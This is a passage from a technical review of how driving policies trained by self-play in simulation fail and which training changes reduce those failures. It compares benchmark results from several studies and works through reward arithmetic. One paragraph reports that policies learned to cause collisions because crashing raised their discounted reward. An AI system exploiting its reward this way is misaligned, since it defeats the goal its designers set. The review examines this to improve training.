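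That split is uncertain. A 4-point difference between two sets of 500 independent episodes has a margin of error of almost 5 points. Using the same scenarios for every pairing should reduce that margin, but Aryan and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. The improvement in reaching the goal is clearer, and almost all of it is in the car's results. When the car that was trained alone met learned pedestrians, it collided less often but ran out of time more often, and it reached its goal no more often than before.

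The car trained alone did worse among pedestrians who never wait, which is surprising because it had trained with exactly those pedestrians. Learned pedestrians may have given the other car more varied practice. The value function's access to the whole scene may also have helped, and it is unclear from the study whether the car trained alone had the same help. The improvement may therefore have come from something other than joint training.

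Aryan and colleagues describe the pedestrians' waiting as emergent, but the reward included a bonus for it. A pedestrian earned 2 points per metre of progress, or 0.3 per step at 1.5 m/s. The bonus for waiting near a fast-approaching car was also 0.3. If the pedestrian received the bonus at every step, an average walker earned as much by waiting as by walking, even before counting the 25 points it would lose in a collision. Real pedestrians receive no such bonus, so the test with pedestrians who never wait better shows how much safer the car itself had become.

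The car still had trouble with jaywalkers. It averaged 8.1 m/s within 3 metres of one, close to its top speed of 8.3 m/s, compared with 5.4 m/s near people on crosswalks. Jaywalkers made 13% of the crossings but were involved in 62% of the collisions. When Aryan and colleagues removed jaywalking, so that everyone used the crosswalks, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. It should have fallen to about 7% if jaywalking had caused those collisions. Either the 62% overstates the role of jaywalking, or the car hit more people on the crosswalks once everyone used them.

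The study reports goals and collisions for the car but not how long the pedestrians waited. A car that gets through because twelve people wait at the kerb therefore scores the same as one that slows down and lets them cross.

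## Which changes to training reduce these failures?

Most remedies change the scenes and drivers a policy trains with, because it learns to handle situations such as a van stopping halfway across a junction by encountering them. Counting other people's delays in the reward can make the policy less selfish, but it doesn't teach the policy what to do in those situations. Other remedies change the training objective to keep the policy close to human driving. A remedy that works among copies of the policy may be much less effective with other drivers.

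### More scenes

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) tested how well plain self-play works with enough recorded scenes. In GPUDrive, they trained one network of about 50,000 parameters to drive up to 64 cars per scene. The network had no memory and observed other cars within 50 metres. The program ran 800 scenes at a time and drew a new set every two million steps, so the policy trained on 10,000 scenes in a day on one graphics card.

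This method is meant to reduce mistakes in unfamiliar situations. A policy can memorize ten training junctions, but with thousands it has to learn behavior that works at most of them. The table shows the results in 10,000 training scenes and 10,000 new ones. Each figure is the share of cars in a scene, averaged over the scenes.

| | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
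| Collided | 0.38% | 0.44% |
| Left the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Neither arrived nor hit anything | 0.13% | 0.14% |

The two columns are almost the same, so the policy had not simply memorised its training scenes. The last row also puts an upper limit on how often cars could have deadlocked without contact, at least within nine seconds. But the same policy drove all the controlled cars, so these results only cover how it drives alongside copies of itself.

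The policy may have learned to cause some of the remaining collisions because crashing can increase its total reward. A car earned 1 for reaching its goal, lost 0.5 for a collision and could drive on afterwards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a goal reached 70 steps later is worth about half as much, so crashing earns more discounted reward if it gets the car there more than about 70 steps sooner. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that this occasionally happens. Training on more scenes would not remove these collisions, because crashing would still earn more reward.

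Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) measured how training on more scenes affects encounters with other drivers. They trained plain self-play policies on different numbers of scenes and tested them in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. The table gives the policies' at-fault collision rates.

| Training scenes | Among replayed cars | Among IDM cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 42.8% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 28.9% |
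| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 3.8% |

Increasing the training set from 10 scenes to 10,000 cut at-fault collisions by about 90%. A further fivefold increase brought no further reduction, and the small rises in the last row could be due to chance. Ordinary scenes contain few close encounters, so adding more of these scenes mostly gives the policy practice at things it can already do.

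The method takes little computing time. It uses the recorded trajectories to set each car's starting position and destination, but not as examples to imitate. Fifty thousand nine-second scenes amount to 125 hours of recorded traffic.

### Drivers with different rewards

Gigaflow varied the drivers more than the places where they drove. It gave cars different sizes and random reward weights, an approach the Tartu team later borrowed for the weights, and it hid part of the surrounding traffic from some cars.

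The Gigaflow policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, using one machine with eight graphics cards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it averages 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in Gigaflow's own simulator, where the policy drives all the moving traffic.

Gigaflow also performs well with other drivers. Besides its high score in CARLA, it scored 93.8 out of 100 on val14, a benchmark that puts one tested car among scripted cars in 14 common kinds of recorded scene. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best rule-based planner in its comparison scored 92.28 and the recorded human path only 82.05. Val14 therefore probably shares the bias towards scripted traffic that *nuPlan-R* exposed. Still, Gigaflow had never trained with that traffic, so its policy must have learned more than the habits of its copies.

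Random weights also make copies behave differently, but they don't settle who goes first at a crossing. Consider the crossing game again, where going alone earns 1, waiting while the other car goes earns 0, and waiting together costs 1. Suppose each car's crash penalty C is now a random number between 0 and 20, which only that car knows. A car does best to go if its penalty is below some threshold c. The other car then goes with probability p = c/20, and at the threshold going and waiting earn the same:

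```
1 − p − c·p  =  p − 1     →     10p² + p − 1 = 0     →     p = 0.27
```

| Crash penalty | Both go and crash | One goes, one waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for every car | 2.8% | 27.8% | 69.4% |
| Random, 0 to 20 | 7.3% | 39.4% | 53.3% |

The average penalty is 10 in both rows. With random penalties, smooth crossings and crashes both become more common, and both cars still wait in more than half of encounters. Neither car can see the other's penalty, so the other's choice looks random. Random penalties help more if a bold car also approaches faster, because the other car can then see the difference and give way.

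Cornelisse and colleagues object that Gigaflow replaced human data with a lot of manual work. Its reward has nine individually tuned terms, and they call this way of producing human-like driving labour-intensive and brittle. Others can reuse that work, as TerraZero and *SHRED* did by basing their vehicle rewards on Gigaflow's. But copying parts of the method doesn't guarantee the same result. The Tartu policies also borrowed from Gigaflow, and they scored about 64 points lower than Gigaflow in CARLA.

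### Scripted and learned road users

TerraZero is a simulator and training system from Applied Intuition, which develops software for automated vehicles. It also randomises rewards and vehicles, and it adds road users that the policy does not control. Some scripted cars follow the IDM in a normal, assertive or cautious mode and may change mode during an episode. Others plan ahead by simulating several possible paths. The simulator also adds parked vehicles, wrecks, construction sites and pedestrians who cross at crosswalks or elsewhere. It hides the destination from 30% of the learned vehicles, which then have to follow the road without a goal.

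Wu and colleagues intend this mixture to prevent the symmetric habits that a policy can develop when it drives among copies of itself. A scripted car's behavior doesn't change when the policy does, so a habit that works only among copies, such as pulling out and relying on the other car to brake, keeps lowering the policy's reward.

They tested the policy on val14 and on InterPlan, which rewrites recorded scenes to include accidents, construction sites, jaywalkers, dense lane changes and overtaking with oncoming traffic. In both benchmarks the policy drives one car among reactive traffic. *SHRED*, by some of the same researchers, used the same simulator but replaced the scripted pedestrians with learned ones and added learned cyclists. A dash means the sources give no score.

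| Policy | val14 | InterPlan, 80 scenes | InterPlan, 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | – | – |
| TerraZero | 94.19 | 70.87 | 71.31 |
| SHRED, only vehicles learn | – | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| SHRED, all road users learn | – | 67.50 | 70.14 |

The best earlier planner, which used hand-written rules, had scored 63.66 on the 80 InterPlan scenes. Wu and colleagues attribute TerraZero's lead to its varied and difficult training scenes. But the systems also differ in rewards, networks and maps, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scripted road users contributed. Wu and colleagues also adjusted the policy's reward weights and vehicle settings for each benchmark, though without retraining it.

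The comparison in *SHRED* is better controlled, because both of its policies used the same maps, vehicle dynamics and vehicle rewards. Training with learned pedestrians and cyclists raised the score by 13.3 points on the small set but only 3.5 on the large one. If the large set includes the small one, the average gain on the other 255 scenes was

```
(335 × 3.49 − 80 × 13.31) / 255  =  0.4 points
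```

Almost all of the improvement would then come from 80 scenes. *SHRED* attributes this to the difficult interactions concentrated in those scenes, which is plausible, but a result from so few scenes is less certain. The TerraZero planner also did better on both sets with scripted pedestrians. Learned pedestrians therefore seem useful, but not necessary, as a source of varied encounters.

Neither paper's InterPlan score measures deadlocks separately. On the large set, TerraZero scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along its route. Some of its cars may have waited indefinitely behind an obstacle or opposite another car, while others may have been slow.

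These methods need more hardware than plain self-play on recorded scenes. The TerraZero planner trained on 16 data-centre graphics cards, and SHRED on 32.

### A human anchor

Varied traffic can make a policy robust without making it drive like a person. When keeping left and keeping right earn the same reward, even a thousand varied simulated drivers can settle on the side that people don't use. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore use a two-stage method that steers self-play towards human habits with a small amount of human driving data.

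The first step is to train a network, called the anchor, to predict what a human driver would do. It learns from pairs of an observation and the human's action, and training maximizes the probability it assigns to the recorded actions. The pairs come only from the car that made each recording, because its trajectory is more accurate than those of the cars around it. The drivers were professionals employed to drive Waymo's cars. The data cover 200 scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes of driving.

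They then freeze the anchor and train a new policy from scratch by self-play, with an extra term in the loss that PPO minimises:

```
loss  =  PPO loss  +  λ · average of D(τ ‖ π)

D(τ ‖ π)  =  Σ  τ(action) · log( τ(action) / π(action) )
```

Here τ gives the anchor's probabilities for each action, π gives the policy's, and the sum runs over all actions. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two agree and grows as they differ more. The weight λ is 0.075 throughout training. The average covers the situations the policy encounters, so the term also applies where no human in the data drove.

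Suppose the anchor waits 80% of the time at a certain kind of junction and goes 20% of the time. A policy that waits 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.43, while one that goes 99% of the time has a divergence of 3.19. If both policies earn about the same reward, training favours waiting. If going earns much more, the extra reward can outweigh the penalty.

The reward also corrects the anchor's mistakes. Among replayed cars, the anchor trained on 30 minutes of data reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in 37% of runs, while the policy trained with that anchor and the reward did so in 96.8%.

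| Human data | Copies: collision | Copies: off-road | Replay: any collision | Replay: at-fault | Replay: off-road | Replay: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

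With 30 minutes of data, the at-fault collision rate among replayed cars fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. But the off-road rate rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the rate of collisions in which the policy was not at fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, so the share of runs without any failure hardly changed.

Part of both increases probably comes from slower driving. Anchored policies took 1.7 times as long to finish an episode, so they had more time to leave the road or be hit. If the risk per step stayed the same, a rate of 0.6% would rise to about 1.0%. The rest of the off-road increase may come from the anchor steering poorly in places its few recordings don't cover. The off-road rate fell slightly with more data, which fits this explanation, but the differences are within the stated margins.

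The anchor also made crashes less severe. In 10,000 replayed scenes, the unanchored policy had 213 at-fault collisions, and 23.3% of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph. An anchored policy had 62, and 2.0% of them were that severe. Severe collisions therefore fell from about 50 to about one, which matters more than the drop in the total because the risk of serious injury rises steeply when the change in speed exceeds 15 mph.

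Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and needs very little human data. However, the policies in the table still used the maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes. Those destinations already favour the legal side of the road, so the anchor was not the only source of human conventions.

### What replayed drivers can show

Replay may exaggerate the benefit of an anchor, because the recorded drivers had already made room for the human driver whom the tested car replaces. A policy that drives more like that human will collide less often, even if it is no better at responding to a driver who does something new.

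The anchored policies stayed closer to the recorded human, with the average distance falling from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the road and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. Scripted cars offer a partial check, since they brake for the car ahead wherever it is. The table gives at-fault collision rates in the 200 difficult scenes.

| Human data | Among replayed cars | Among IDM cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
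| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With 30 minutes of data, the rate fell by almost half among replayed cars but by a quarter among scripted ones. With three hours, it barely fell among scripted cars. Each figure has a standard error of at least 0.3 points, so the order of the rows is unreliable. But every anchored policy improved less among scripted cars than among replayed ones, as one would expect if part of the gain in replay came from staying close to the recorded path.

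IDM cars are also a poor substitute for people. Neither test includes a driver who might hesitate, wave the car through or insist on going first. Cornelisse and colleagues say it remains an open question how far these results carry over to real roads.

The recordings were not so similar that any method could learn from 30 minutes of them. The imitation model SMART, trained on the same 30 minutes, had an at-fault rate of 12.5% among replayed cars, against 0.7% for anchored self-play. But both methods were trained and tested on recordings from one company, so other cities or less careful drivers might require more data.

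### A larger reference model

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchors self-play to a much more capable model of human driving. This reference model is a version of SMART with about 3.2 million parameters, trained on Waymo's full training set and then fine-tuned in simulation. The policy has only 65,000 parameters and uses its own car's observations, while the reference model uses the positions and past movements of every road user in the scene.

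```
reward     =  task reward  +  α · log( reference's probability of the chosen action )

objective  =  PPO objective  −  β · D(π ‖ reference)
```

The policy and the reference trade places inside D compared with the loss used by Cornelisse and colleagues, which changes what the penalty discourages. For the junction where people wait 80% of the time, the two versions give:

| Policy | D(human ‖ policy) | D(policy ‖ human) |
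|---|---|---|
| Waits 99% of the time | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Goes 99% of the time | 3.19 | 1.54 |

Both versions penalise the unusual habit more. The left version also penalises a policy for dropping something people sometimes do, while the right version mainly penalises it for doing what people rarely do. Chang and colleagues can therefore get a policy that consistently picks one of several human options. Neither study compared the two versions.

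Their main test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. It simulates each recorded scene 32 times and scores, from 0 to 1, how well the spread of simulated movements matches what the people in the recording did. Wu and colleagues ran the same test on TerraZero. In the table, the policy drives every vehicle, so the collision rates show how often it crashes when driving among copies of itself.

| Method | Use of human driving | Realism | Collisions | Off-road |
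|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none in the loss | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Self-play with a simple imitation anchor | anchor | 0.716 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| SPACeR | large reference model | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| TerraZero | none | 0.740 | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Reference model alone | direct imitation | 0.766 | 6% | 9% |

SPACeR's large anchor made the policy's movements more realistic but hardly changed how often its cars collided. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their small anchor cut collisions among copies of their policy from 1.0% to 0.2%. However, they trained for 20 billion steps, compared with SPACeR's one billion, and also controlled pedestrians and cyclists, who followed recordings in SPACeR's main experiments. Because of these differences, the studies do not show that a small anchor is better than a large one.

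TerraZero almost matched SPACeR's realism with far fewer collisions and without imitation. But it was also trained on more hardware and in a different simulator, so this does not prove that anchors are unnecessary. The realism score can also penalise safe driving. Chang and colleagues show a car that drives safely straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park. It received a low map-adherence score in the challenge even though it never left the road.

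The reference model's quality mattered surprisingly little. With a reference model of 0.3 million parameters that scored only 0.636 itself, the policy still reached 0.732. Most of the improvement came from the divergence term, and rewarding probable actions without it slightly lowered realism. The weak model's success is consistent with that of the 30-minute anchor. In both cases, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, the human data may only need to favour some habits over others.

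A SPACeR run takes 24 to 48 hours on one data-centre graphics card. The reference model is more demanding because it requires the whole recorded dataset before self-play can begin.

### Harder partners

Another approach is to give the policy more practice where it still fails. In a simple form, the program reuses some of its own driving data more than the rest. Wu and colleagues cut the data into segments and choose each one with a probability proportional to

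```
( Σ |advantage| )^α
```

where the sum covers the steps in the segment. A large advantage, positive or negative, means that something unexpected happened. With α = 0.85, the value that Cornelisse and colleagues use, a segment with 100 times the total advantage is about 50 times as likely to enter an update. This makes better use of rare encounters but can't create encounters that never occur.

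Adversarial training rewards other cars for making the policy crash, then trains the policy against those cars. An unrestricted adversary soon learns to ram, and the policy can learn little from a crash it could not avoid. Nishiyama and colleagues found no way to avoid about a third of the crashes among diverse drivers at their crossing. Training on such crashes could make a policy too cautious at junctions, which would lower both its collision rate and its goal rate.

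Asymmetric self-play, which Zhang, Biswas and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), avoids impossible scenes. A teacher policy creates scenes that it can drive through itself but that the student cannot. In a simplified version, the teacher earns 1 if it succeeds and the student fails. If the two outcomes are independent, its average reward is its own success rate times the student's failure rate:

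| Scene | Teacher succeeds | Student succeeds | Teacher's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty junction | 99% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Another car rams the driver | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Another car cuts in late | 90% | 40% | 0.54 |
| The same cut-in, after practice | 90% | 85% | 0.14 |

The teacher earns the most reward for creating late cut-ins, and moves on to other scenes once the student can handle them. Zhang and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions in both ordinary and rare scenes. The method requires training a second policy, and it can't expose a weakness that both policies share. If the teacher also gets stuck when it meets an oncoming car in a narrow street, it earns no reward for creating that scene, so the student never practises it.

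Policies can also be retrained after ordinary self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues report that their 2025 policies were only partly robust in scenes unlike the training data, but reached near-perfect results in those cases after a few minutes of fine-tuning. This makes known failures quick to repair, but it is less reassuring about failures that nobody has found yet. A policy that adapts so quickly might also lose some of its earlier skill. In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues suggested, but did not test, adding a further stage of training on difficult human recordings in which the other cars do not respond, and letting the anchor drive some of the other cars.

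### Remedies and failures

Most of the evidence concerns failures in unfamiliar states, partly because a collision rate or benchmark score is enough to measure progress on them. Testing for incompatible conventions requires several training runs and cross-play. The cross-play tests of anchored policies in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* come closest to this, but they include no unanchored policies for comparison. Measuring deadlock requires separately counting cars that stop for each other, and measuring selfish driving requires tracking the delay a car causes.

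In the table, "no direct test" means none of these studies measured the failure both with and without the remedy. The last row adds Peng and colleagues' reward mixing and Psarou and colleagues' marginal-cost reward.

| Remedy | Unfamiliar states | Deadlock | Incompatible conventions | Selfish driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More scenes | Far fewer at-fault collisions with replayed and scripted cars, up to about 10,000 scenes | No direct test; rare among copies | No direct test | No direct test |
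| Varied rewards and vehicles | No direct test; high scores in new traffic | No direct test; gridlocks with scripted cars remain | No direct test | No direct test |
| Learned pedestrians and cyclists | Higher InterPlan scores, mainly in 80 scenes | No direct test | No direct test | No direct test |
| Human anchor | Fewer at-fault collisions with replayed cars, smaller gain with scripted cars | No direct test | No direct test; anchored runs work together | No direct test; videos show more yielding |
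| Harder partners | Fewer collisions in ordinary and rare scenes | No direct test | No direct test | No direct test |
| Rewards that count other cars | No direct test | More arrivals at a junction where cars had blocked each other | No direct test | Less delay for other drivers in a route-choice study |
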